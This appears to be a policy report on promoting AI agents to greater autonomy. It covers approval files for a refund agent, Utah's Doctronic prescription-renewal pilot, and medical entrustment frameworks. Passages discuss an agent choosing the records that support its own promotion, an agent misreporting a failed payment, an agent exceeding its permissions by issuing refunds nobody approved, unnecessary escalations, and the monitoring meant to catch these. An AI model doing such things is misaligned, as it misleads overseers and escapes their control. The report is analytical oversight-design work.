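GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds digital government services, expanded its use of coding assistants in phases. In the first phase, only its own employees could use them, on low-risk systems and without external tools. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and monitoring, tested the guardrails against attacks and made approvals less mentally demanding. Further expansion therefore depended on the agency's own safeguards as well as the assistants' performance. AWS's score measures only the agent, so an agent could qualify for T4 before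 anyone was ready to audit its work.

In Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, a demotion can apply to a single action. Users can approve certain commands in advance, but if the monitoring system flags one as suspicious, the agent must ask for approval again.

### Who signs, and on what evidence?

AWS's promotion rule doesn't include a human decision, but its operating guidance requires one. *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* classifies an increase in autonomy as a high-risk change, along with a new model or altered guardrails. The change must pass automated tests, and then several people must approve it, including the technical lead and the business owner. If an approver doesn't respond, the request goes to a backup. A firm can follow both documents by requiring the score before anyone can request a promotion, and having people decide whether to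 grant it.

The approvers need a file that someone else can check later. AWS advises firms to set the pass criteria beforehand, test the rollback procedure every quarter, and log each reviewer's identity, reasons and time of decision. A file for the refund agent might contain the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Refunds under $20 for damaged goods move from the approval stage to the autonomous stage |
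| Version | Version numbers of the model, prompt and tools |
| Standard | Error rate below 1.5%, set before the trial |
| Evidence | Blind review of 250 random claims with no errors; a list of excluded claims, with reasons |
| Limits | 50 refunds and $500 a day |
| Demotion triggers | Three wrong refunds in 50, or one disclosure of another customer's data |
| Rollback test | Date on which staff moved the agent back and confirmed that it had to ask |
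| Decision | Names, dates, reasons and objections, with a date for the next review |

The business owner would probably be the head of customer service, whose department saves the clerks' time, and the technical lead may have built the agent, so both stand to gain from the promotion they are asked to approve. IMDA's illustration of how a firm might divide responsibilities has a similar weakness, because the product team plans the phased rollout, tests the agent and monitors it afterwards. A separate cybersecurity team looks for vulnerabilities but doesn't check whether refunds are correct.

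A team can skew the result without falsifying anything. If it decides that three of the weak agent's eight errors were the customer's fault, accuracy rises from 84% to 90%, and the total rises from 96 to 97.5. If it instead moves ten points of weight from accuracy to efficiency, the total rises to 97.6, although the agent hasn't changed. AWS puts the scoring model in configuration rather than code, so the weights would be easy to change. Changes to the scoring should need the same signatures as a promotion.

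Clerks' own interests can affect which proposals they approve. Even a perfect agent falls below 96 if clerks reject more than 20% of its proposals, so clerks who fear for their jobs could hold it back. Clerks whose manager judges them on speed have a reason to approve everything.

The agent also supplies some of the evidence used to judge it. AWS's compliance measure gives credit for reasoning that the agent writes. Yet AWS's security guidance warns that an agent's own confidence is less useful for judging high-risk actions, because the agent wouldn't have proposed an action it thought was wrong. In the *Earned Autonomy* demonstration, an AI agent files the request for promotion and selects the records that support it. A person approves the request, but should also see the failures and a random sample of records. The six agencies recommend keeping agents from writing to their own logs, comparing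 their reports with independent monitoring, and having third parties review systems with extensive privileges.

The retailer could ask its finance team, which has to account for wrong refunds, to draw the sample and arrange the blind review. The product team would present the case for promotion, and finance could veto it. But finance may be too cautious, since it would share the blame for a loss and get no credit for the hours saved. The file should therefore also state how many hours of clerks' time the promotion would save.

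## A worked case: Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

The state of Utah has signed a promotion plan of this kind with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI system renews prescriptions for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. At first, a doctor checks every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Later, the system may send renewals itself, and doctors check them afterwards.

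Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorise a prescription. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree with the relevant regulator to relax a state rule for one company for a limited time. The Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. It is still headed "draft", although all the parties signed it in October 2025. The state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for authorising renewals, or against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on them. Patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic must report to the Office every month, and either of them can end the agreement at any time.

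### What the system may renew

A renewal goes through six steps:

1. The patient opens an account, and an outside service verifies her identity.
2. She uploads a photo of her pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose, and checks that the name on the label is hers.
3. The system looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a US network for prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
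4. It asks about her condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. It applies clinical guidelines, then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor.
6. The pharmacy receives the approved renewal with a note that it came from an AI system. The pharmacist can refer it back to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs, including amlodipine for blood pressure, metformin for diabetes and sertraline for depression. Doctronic also left out injectable drugs. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, though the agreement doesn't specify the number and refers to the accepted standard of care for each drug.

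The pilot limits the AI to a list of drugs and a 90-day supply, but some drugs on the list are still dangerous for the wrong patient. Apixaban, for example, prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, which could happen well before a 90-day supply runs out.

### Three phases without a published pass mark

The signed agreement sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | Stage on the permission ladder |
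|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Approval |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Autonomous |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Autonomous |

The system starts acting alone when phase two begins. Phase three only reduces how much of its work doctors review, but that makes errors much harder to find. If ten of 1,000 renewals in a month are wrong, a 5% sample has about a 60% chance of missing all ten, and a 10% sample has about a 35% chance. A patient may also finish a 30-day supply before a doctor reviews her case.

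To leave phase one, Doctronic has to report the share of requests that the AI approves, how often the reviewing doctor agrees with the AI, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The agreement doesn't set a required number for any of these. It also doesn't specify whether a higher approval share is better, and an AI could raise that share by being less careful.

Later statements don't give the number either. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a clinical AI tool must usually reach a numeric rate of agreement with doctors before it advances, but gives no rate for Doctronic. If officials have no fixed figure, they can decide whether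 a result is good enough after seeing it.

#### 250 of what?

Published accounts differ on the length of phase one. The signed agreement sets it at 250 patients in total, while Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January 2026 that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The Office's FAQ largely resolves the discrepancy. The state has changed the agreement, and each group of medicines can now move to phase two after 250 prescriptions in that group have been filled, if the Office approves.

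The new rule fixes a serious problem. Under the old one, blood thinners would have advanced along with all the other drugs even if only a handful of the first 250 patients took them. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches phase two. But the classes are broad. One includes both hay fever tablets and steroids such as prednisone, so 250 prescriptions in that class could include very few for steroids.

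The new rule also counts prescriptions, whereas the signed text counted patients. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If every patient renewed two drugs in the same group, 250 prescriptions would cover only 125 people, and one mistake in a patient's medical history could affect both renewals.

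Accounts of phase two also conflict. Fierce Healthcare describes it as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every renewal for the 1,000 patients. The agreement's version probably still applies, because the state's April letter also describes a clinician's review soon after the prescription is issued, and the FAQ mentions no change. By the rule of three, 1,000 reviewed cases without an error would rule out error rates above 0.3%. A 10% sample without an error would only rule out rates above 3%.

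### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published a datasheet on the pilot's first five months. The table combines the figures in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* with those in Fierce Healthcare's report and converts them to cases per 100 requests.

| Result | Reported share | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 72 |
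| First doctor agreed | 91% of recommendations | 66 |
| First or second doctor agreed | 97% of recommendations | 70 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 28% of requests | 28 |
| Doctor agreed that it should | 69% of these escalations | 19 |
| Doctor found the AI too cautious | 31% of these escalations | 9 |

When the first doctor did not accept a recommendation, it was because she wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then reviewed the case and usually thought the renewal could go ahead, which raised the figure from 91% to 97%.

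The second opinion can only raise the figure, because nobody reports a second doctor checking the renewals that the first had accepted. If a second doctor had checked every renewal and also objected to 9% of the recommendations, with both doctors objecting to the same 3%, at least one doctor would have objected to 15%. The same system could therefore score 85% if both doctors had to agree with it, 91% if only one doctor's opinion counted, or 97% if agreement from either doctor was enough.

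Utah reported in slides for its Medical Licensing Board that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The comparison is reasonable because doctors differ in how much information they want before renewing a drug. The result suggests that many of the 9% reflected doctors' preferences rather than errors by the AI.

Neither news report gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended renewal in 180, and both doctors would have objected to about five of those. With so few cases, the true rate at which both doctors object could be nearly 6%. The figures also have two other weaknesses that even several thousand cases would not fix.

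First, the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the company needs a high agreement rate to advance. They were also reviewing a recommendation the AI had already made, which makes automation bias more likely. Still, they did object to some renewals, and a doctor who signs a prescription has her own reputation to protect.

The other weakness is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient takes metformin, and her kidneys have deteriorated since her last check-up without her knowing. Surescripts shows which drugs she has received but not her kidney tests, so the AI recommends a renewal. The doctor reads the same answers and drug record, and agrees. The case counts towards the 91%, although a doctor with the patient's full record might have stopped the drug.

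The state has begun an independent evaluation, which its slides describe as validating the data Doctronic reported. Outside doctors could remove the conflict of interest, but to find errors like the metformin renewal, they would also need records from the patients' regular clinics.

When Doctronic applied, its own team had studied 500 urgent-care cases. The AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of them, though its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Urgent care differs from renewing prescriptions, and the lower rate on actual renewals shows why the state was right to measure agreement on renewals separately.

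#### Too much caution and too few incidents

Doctors thought 31% of the escalations were unnecessary, or about nine in every 100 requests. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, said the company could adjust the system to approve more of these. The Office says it is in no hurry because it welcomes caution in a new system. After any such adjustment, reviewers would need to check whether the system had become too lenient with the other 19 escalated requests in every 100.

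About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the Office of any serious safety incident. Where Doctronic's doctors disagreed with the AI, the company rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". However, doctors had to authorise every prescription during those months, so the record shows only how safe the AI was with a doctor's help. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

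### The Medical Licensing Board objects

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also said that a renewal is not routine paperwork, because the doctor has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. They warned that without this reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

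The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. Officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI had to ask about most of the things the Board had listed, and that a doctor still approved every renewal. They invited the Board to examine the results. Eleven of the Board's 14 members had signed its letter, and officials said the Board should have agreed on it in a public meeting.

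The state's answer is convincing for phase one, since a doctor could stop any bad renewal. It doesn't settle whether the system should ever enter phase two, which was the Board's larger concern. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, similarly objected in May that doctors' review would become occasional rather than continuous. In a joint letter with other physician groups, the American College of Physicians pointed out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a condition is getting worse. An automatic renewal may remove that chance even if the renewal is correct.

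However, the Board compared the AI with a careful doctor, and ordinary renewals often get less care. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) noted that many clinics process renewals in a queue, where a covering clinician gives each one little attention. Utah pharmacists may also supply an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. The Office conceded that this was not a complete defence. A pharmacist usually talks to the patient in person, and a patient's recent history matters most in long-term illness.

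#### What the state changed

In the memo, the Office considered requiring access to each patient's health record. It decided against a strict rule because that would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, including some of the 22% of Utah adults who have no regular primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and that Doctronic record the reason if a patient declines both.

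The Office argued in part that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most. But the same memo proposed much tighter rules for several drugs still on the list. Patients on apixaban would answer questions about bleeding before every refill, get only 30 days' supply at first, and see a doctor after about 90 days. The system would also need current laboratory results before it released the drug. If Doctronic follows these rules, its lack of health records will matter less for blood thinners, but the proposal suggests that the original list was too generous.

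The Office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. According to its FAQ, the state has since taken flecainide off the list, along with butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets.

TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), found the agreement unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an AI error injures a patient, and warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted system without facing the original level of scrutiny. In its terms of service, Doctronic claimed that it could not be liable for medical malpractice, and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot.

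Outside security testers also tried to manipulate the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says only that they found potential vulnerabilities, that typical users are unlikely to come to harm, and that the system firmly blocks controlled substances. The assurance about typical users doesn't cover people who lie to get a drug. The drug list is a more useful protection in those cases, because it limits which drugs people can get by lying.

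#### Still in phase one?

Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. By then the Office and the Board had set up a joint working group. The 12-month agreement ended in late October 2026. The contract allows one extension of up to a year, but the Office's FAQ says the Office may grant two. Any extension needs a new decision. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), published on 4 November, says the state kept the Doctronic pilot and dropped two drugs, but mentions neither an extension nor a move to phase two.

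### Stricter terms in the later agreements

Utah has since made agreements with other companies, and some of them include the numbers that Doctronic's lacks. Legion Health renews mental health prescriptions. Nolla Health's AI is allowed to do more than either company's, because it may write a patient's first acne prescription as well as renew it. The table's source for Legion is the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*. Its sources for Nolla are HealthDay and a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

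| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed before issue | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Reviewed afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Final phase | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | No published figure | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, and no missed "hard stops" |

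Doctronic's five-month results show how much depends on the definition of agreement. The first reviewer agreed with the system 91% of the time, which would fail both companies' tests. Counting agreement from either reviewer raises the rate to 97%, which would pass Nolla's 95% threshold but fail Legion's. The three systems do different tasks, so these rates can't be used to rank them, but a threshold is of little use without a rule for whose opinion counts. According to Holland & Knight, two physicians review each Nolla prescription in the first phase, so the same question will arise whenever they disagree.

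Nolla's 95% agreement requirement is low for a company that writes first prescriptions. Five disagreements among 100 prescriptions would be consistent with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. Legion is allowed at most four in its first 250, which rules out rates much above 4%. Nolla's looser standard is easier to defend because the company may prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin. Its chief executive says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, doubts that any AI can meet the standard required to practise medicine alone.

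A hard stop is a case that the AI must hand to a physician immediately because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug. The agreement allows no misses, but 100 patients may include very few hard stops. If there are only ten and the AI catches them all, it could still miss about a quarter of hard stops in the long run. Nolla could safely test this before launch with several hundred invented patients who don't qualify.

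The other two agreements the state announced in October 2026 also reduce human review in steps. August AI will refill medicines for adults in stable condition, and Expect Fitness will draft pelvic floor exercise plans that physical therapists will review at first. HealthDay reports that both companies need written approval from regulators before reducing human oversight. Nolla met with the Medical Licensing Board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the Board will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions.

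## What medical and professional training teaches about granting independence

Junior doctors must eventually treat patients alone, and teaching hospitals have long had to decide when each one is ready, just as Utah has to with Doctronic. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, who studies medical education at Utrecht's university hospital, proposed making that decision one task at a time. He called each task an entrustable professional activity, or EPA.

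### Entrusting a task

An entrustable professional activity (EPA) is a piece of work that a supervisor can hand over to a trainee. The term describes the work itself, not the skills of the person doing it. *Entrustment as Assessment* (ten Cate, 2016) gives examples such as performing a lumbar puncture on a child and chairing a meeting with a patient's family. According to *Entrustable professional activities versus competencies and skills* (ten Cate and Schumacher, 2022), the work must have a beginning and an end, stand on its own, be observable, produce a recognised result and be restricted to qualified people.

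Interpreting is an example from outside medicine. Speaking Arabic is a skill, but interpreting for a patient or at a diplomatic meeting is an entrustable professional activity (EPA), because someone has to do the job and other people rely on the result. Fluency is the main requirement, but an interpreter also needs to keep confidences. An institution may require her to pass its own test before she starts, even if her training programme already trusts her.

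The retailer's equivalent of an EPA is an action type, such as "refunding damaged goods under $50". This is work the retailer can hand over, whereas "good at customer service" only describes the agent. Medical schools sometimes confuse the two. The US list of core EPAs for new doctors includes collaborating as a member of a team, which has no clear end or result. Ten Cate and Schumacher suggest replacing such entries with narrower ones, such as chairing the team's meetings.

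### Five levels of supervision

For each EPA, a supervisor can choose among five levels of supervision. The table combines ten Cate's descriptions of these levels with wording from *Bridging the gap*, a study of first-year doctors in emergency departments, and from *Proposed definition of competencies for surgical neuro-oncology training*.

| Level | What the trainee may do | Closest stage for an agent | Where the match fails |
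|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch, but not do the work | Suggestion and draft | The agent contributes advice or a finished draft |
| 2 | Do the work while a supervisor watches and steps in | Approval | The clerk sees a proposal, not the work behind it |
| 3 | Do the work and call a supervisor if needed | Autonomous, with difficult cases passed to a clerk | The agent may not recognise a difficult case |
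| 4 | Do the work unsupervised | Autonomous | Staff may still check a sample |
| 5 | Supervise junior trainees | None | The ladder covers an agent's own actions only |

The approval stage gives weaker supervision than level 2, where a surgeon stands beside the trainee and can take over if a hand slips. The clerk approving the agent's payment sees an amount and a payee, and may not notice that the agent opened the wrong order five steps earlier.

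The permission ladder also does not distinguish between levels 3 and 4 of the medical scale. At level 3, the patient's safety depends on the trainee knowing when to call for help, so a supervisor has to judge that ability as well as the trainee's technique. A doctor normally learns to do a task unsupervised before supervising others at level 5, but a firm can have a new agent supervise another, as Anthropic did in Project Vend.

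Some medical schools use finer steps. *Implementation of Core Entrustable Professional Activities in the Internal Medicine Clerkship* (Lister, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of Minnesota's scale, which has separate levels for work the supervisor double-checked completely and work where she double-checked only the key elements. The retailer could divide the autonomous stage the same way, checking every refund the next morning at first and only a sample later. Utah's plan has a similar step between its second and third phases.

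A level means little if it doesn't change what the trainee may do. In the hospitals that *Bridging the gap* covers, first-year doctors must always be supervised in the emergency department, so level 4 may be out of reach however good they are. Ten Cate and Schumacher warn that entrustment can then become a "paper exercise", in which trainees collect ticks to reach the next stage of training. They also describe the opposite mistake, in which supervisors presume residents are ready because they have reached a certain year. A retailer would make the same mistake if it promoted an agent because three months had passed without trouble.

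### One patient tonight, or every patient from now on

*Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* (Kleijer, Pool and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ad hoc from summative decisions. A supervisor who leaves a trainee alone with a patient for an hour makes an ad hoc decision and can decide differently the next day. A summative decision gives the trainee lasting permission, like a licence that covers only one entrustable professional activity (EPA). The paper recommends that a team make summative decisions, using direct observation, monitoring over time, structured conversations with the trainee and the results of the trainee's care.

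A clerk who approves a $200 refund makes an even narrower decision than the supervisor does, because she approves only one payment. Her approval is not a vote to promote the agent, since she may have checked the order herself and be quite unwilling to let the agent pay such refunds alone. People make the summative decision when they sign the promotion file, which can draw on all four kinds of evidence. The retailer has an advantage in the structured conversation because it can ask the agent what it would do if the courier's tracking data were missing, then remove the data in a test and see whether the agent does what it said.

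#### Help given and help needed

The O-SCORE shows how easily people confuse a record of past help with a judgement about the future. *The Ottawa Surgical Competency Operating Room Evaluation (O-SCORE)* (Gofton, Dudek and colleagues, 2012) introduced the scale to rate how well a trainee performs an entire operation. The supervising surgeon picks one of five statements, from "I had to do" (lowest) to "I did not need to be there" (highest). Surgeons found the language natural, and other specialties adopted it.

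Ten years later, Gofton helped correct a common reading of the scores. In *Reframing the O-SCORE as a Retrospective Supervision Scale Using Validity Theory*, Tavares, Gofton and colleagues (2022) argue that a score records how much help the surgeon gave in one operation, which depends on the surgeon's comfort and the difficulty of the case as well as the trainee's performance. A score alone does not show how much help the trainee will need in the next operation, although a committee can combine it with other evidence to judge that. A prospective scale instead rates what the trainee should be allowed to do. The levels quoted in *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments* range from being present without permission to act, up to supervising juniors.

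The retailer's approval log is also retrospective. For a sample of reviews, the retailer could add a prospective question asking the clerk whether the agent should handle the next similar claim without her. A clerk who changed nothing could then still answer no if she had to look up a warranty before she felt sure.

Prospective answers are also an imprecise measure of skill. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance* compared supervisors' levels of trust in students with ratings of the same students' skills. Depending on the task, 83% to 94% of the students trusted to work unsupervised had the highest skill ratings. The middle levels of trust were much less informative. Among students whose written notes still needed a full double-check, 55.5% were around the competent level and 41.4% were already close to advanced or better.

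### Qualities other than skill

A supervisor who leaves a trainee alone also has to predict what she will do when something goes wrong. *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision* (ten Cate and Chen, 2020) analysed ten studies of what supervisors look for and grouped the answers into five qualities. The last column of the table suggests what could count as evidence of each quality in the refund agent.

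| Quality | What supervisors look for | Possible evidence in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Knowledge and skill for the task in varied circumstances | Correct decisions in a blind review of that action type |
| Reliability | Thorough, predictable work and accurate records | The same decision when staff rerun or reword a claim |
| Integrity | Truthfulness, admitting errors, putting patients first | Case notes that match the gateway's log |
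| Humility | Knowing one's limits, asking for help, learning from feedback | Passing on claims that the policy doesn't cover |
| Agency | Anticipating problems and speaking up unprompted | Reporting that several cracked kettles came from one batch |

Integrity is easiest to test when the truth is inconvenient. For example, the retailer could make a payment fail in a test system and see whether the agent still tells the customer that her money is on its way. Supervisors in the studies trusted trainees who volunteered an omission more than those who admitted it only when asked, so the test should include cases where nobody asks the agent about the failure.

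Ten Cate and Chen use "agency" to mean initiative, including acting on a problem outside one's strict duties. Feng and colleagues use the word differently. Such initiative could be dangerous in software. An agent that notices the faulty batch and refunds everyone who bought a kettle has shown initiative and exceeded its permissions. The retailer should want it to report the pattern and wait.

Humility can be measured by whether the agent escalates when it should, which requires counting both missed and unnecessary escalations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims ought to go to a clerk. Agent A escalates 65 claims, including 45 of those 50. Agent B escalates 250, including 48. B misses three fewer difficult claims, but clerks have to handle 185 more cases, which takes 9.25 hours at three minutes each and costs $185. That is about $62 for each extra claim B catches, more than a wrong small refund can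 cost. A is therefore the better choice for these refunds, but B would be better if a missed escalation could disclose a customer's address.

Utah's published finding that 31% of Doctronic's escalations were unnecessary doesn't measure how often the system failed to escalate when it should have. Estimating that rate requires a blind review of cases the system handled itself, or planted test cases that it should escalate.

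Ten Cate and Chen advise against turning the five qualities into a rating form, because a form loses much of what an experienced supervisor notices. They prefer an overall judgement made with the qualities in mind. This seems sensible for people, whose honesty about one patient is some evidence of how they will treat the next. An overall judgement is riskier for an agent that writes fluent, polite text whether or not its decision is right, so the retailer has better reason to measure each quality separately.

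### How many ratings does a dependable judgement need?

Researchers measure how dependable ratings are with a coefficient from 0 to 1. The coefficient is the share of the variation in trainees' average ratings that comes from real differences between the trainees. Many studies treat 0.70 as the minimum.

*Direct observation of procedural skills (DOPS) assessment in diagnostic gastroscopy* analysed ratings of UK trainees who were learning to examine the stomach with a camera. Only 31% of the variation in scores came from the trainees' ability. Differences in how strict assessors were contributed 8%, other subjective differences between assessors 18%, and differences between cases 43%. A simple formula closely reproduces the study's results:

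reliability = 31 ÷ (31 + 26 ÷ assessors + 43 ÷ observations)

The 26 is the sum of the two assessor effects. With three assessors who each watch three procedures, the result is 0.70. With one assessor it can never exceed 31 ÷ 57, or 0.54, because more observations average out the differences between cases but not the assessor's strictness, which affects every score. Nine assessors who each watched one procedure would reach 0.80 from the same number of observations as the three assessors.

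Other studies give very different requirements. *How well do workplace-based assessments support summative entrustment decisions?* (Ryan, Gielissen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 53,565 ratings of medical students, and *There is no "too small" for frequent workplace-based assessment* studied anaesthesia trainees.

| People rated | Variation due to the person rated | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
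| Gastroscopy trainees | 31% | 9, from 3 assessors, for 0.70 |
| Anaesthesia trainees | 21% | 12, from 4 supervisors, for 0.70 |
| Students at seven medical schools | Under 10% in 59 of 77 analyses | From 3 to more than 560, median 60, for 0.70 |
| Students in Minnesota | Not stated | 5, from 5 assessors, for 0.80 |

Lister and colleagues credit Minnesota's low figure partly to specially trained coaches and a simpler scale. But in the data from seven schools, neither designated assessors nor altered scales consistently improved reliability. The Minnesota figure also comes from 72 students and a single EPA, taking a history and examining the patient. Five ratings for each of the 13 core EPAs would total 65, but students averaged 25 in the eight-week course. The school leaves the formal decision to trained committees, which review results from several courses.

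Supervisors' habits explain some of the disagreement. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training* describes a range from micromanagers, who delegate very little, to minimalists, who allow almost total autonomy. Reputation may matter too. In *Entrustment and Simulated Performance of Neurocritical Care Advanced Practice Providers*, more experienced staff received higher ratings, which could reflect real skill or assessors' respect for seniority. Kleijer and colleagues argue that some disagreement is legitimate because experts notice different things. That argument applies less to a retailer handling the return of a $45 kettle, because the returns policy usually gives one right answer.

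If one clerk reviews all 250 claims in the promotion file and misreads a clause, the error will affect the whole result. The retailer should divide the claims among several clerks but give some claims to all of them, so that it can see where they disagree.

These medical figures measure how consistently raters distinguish one trainee from another, so they do not justify promoting an agent after a dozen good cases. By the calculation behind the rule of three, an agent with no errors in a dozen cases could still have a true error rate of 22%. Hospitals can act on so few observations because a trainee has already completed years of study and examinations, and can usually call a senior colleague. The agent has no comparable history in the retailer's work, so more of the evidence has to come from the 200 clean cases.

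A required number can also become the goal. *Beyond the Numbers*, a 2026 study of 16 medical interns, reports that some described their minimum number of observations as a "numbers game" and felt that supervisors had entrusted them too early. All 16 later passed their licensing examinations, so they may have been readier than they felt. A product team that needs 200 clean refunds could similarly reach that number by choosing easy ones, which is another reason for finance to draw the sample.

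### An agent is not a junior doctor

In some respects an agent is easier to assess than a trainee. Minnesota students were rated an average of only 0.4 times on recognising a patient who needs urgent care, because an eight-week course offers few chances to observe that skill. The retailer can invent 500 rare claims and test the agent on them in an afternoon. It can also give two agents the same cases, which removes the largest source of variation in the gastroscopy scores. Once the agent is good enough, the retailer can copy it immediately, while a hospital has to train each doctor separately.

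Copying an agent also copies its mistakes. Suppose 50 clerks each have an independent 2% chance of misreading a new clause in the policy. On average one of them misreads it, and a colleague may notice that her decisions differ. If the retailer instead runs 50 copies of one agent with the same 2% chance, usually none of them misreads the clause, but one time in 50 they all do. The average number of misreadings is the same, but the worst case is far worse, and no copy disagrees with the others to reveal the mistake. However, one correction fixes all 50 copies.

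A doctor's skills also change slowly, so her permission can reasonably last for years, while an agent's clean record covers only one version.

Medical educators have a reason to grant independence that the retailer lacks. Ten Cate and Schumacher say that responsibility helps trainees learn, and that those who never experience it need more supervision after they graduate. The refund agent doesn't improve by working alone unless its developers use the results to change it, and then the retailer has a new version to test. Requiring approval for another month takes up clerks' time but doesn't slow the agent's improvement.

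The threat of punishment also doesn't influence the agent. A medical board can fine a careless doctor or take away her licence, which gives her a personal reason to call for help when she is unsure. An agent may escalate just as often, but because its developers trained or instructed it to. The retailer therefore needs a named person who is accountable for each action type, and an agreement with its supplier about who pays for mistakes.

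### Should clinical AI have a licence?

Some researchers want to build that accountability into law. The United States regulates medical AI mainly as a device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 tools as devices, mostly for narrow tasks. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI systems prescribe drugs without a person's sign-off. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues, 2025) proposes licensing such systems much as states license clinicians.

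Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out how this could work:

1. The AI system passes technical tests for specified tasks, then works under supervision at accredited health systems in an AI "residency".
2. A licence states which tasks it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy.
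3. Each hospital decides which of those tasks to allow locally, and can withdraw permission.
4. The system repeats updated tests every year, and the board reviews its clinical results.
5. A digital licensing board handles complaints. It can order changes, suspend or revoke the licence, and publish what it did.

The licence would set a maximum stage for each task, and the hospital would choose a stage within that limit. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for higher-risk tasks or under a restricted licence. Developers would become liable where the AI has more autonomy, which would give them a financial reason not to seek independence for it too early. However, a yearly test seems too infrequent for software that can change several times a year.

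According to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter have endorsed licensing, which they consider especially important for systems that plan and carry out tasks without human supervision.

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) were more cautious in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in the journal that published the proposal. They called it "a clever thought experiment" and pointed to the difficulty of deciding who is responsible and finding regulators with enough expertise. One company may build the underlying model, another adapt it and others supply plug-ins. Bressman and colleagues use this to argue against device regulation, but a licensing board would face the same problem when deciding which company must fix a fault.

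Bressman, who supports licences for AI, calls Utah's pilot a flawed model for regulation in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). He told The Philadelphia Inquirer for *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the state should have demanded data on prescription refills before the launch. In his view, Utah has in effect given software a medical licence without the testing and training that doctors undergo. The pilot's first phase resembles the supervised residency he proposes, except that his plan would use accredited centres instead of the company's own doctors.

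The Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours wider use of AI, draws a more permissive lesson from medical training. Its *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) cites nurse practitioners and physician assistants as professions that advanced through supervised practice. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, many of the licensing bills in Iowa, Idaho and other states follow the institute's template, and the institute attributes opposition mainly to health workers' economic fears. Utah's Medical Licensing Board, however, objected mainly on clinical grounds.

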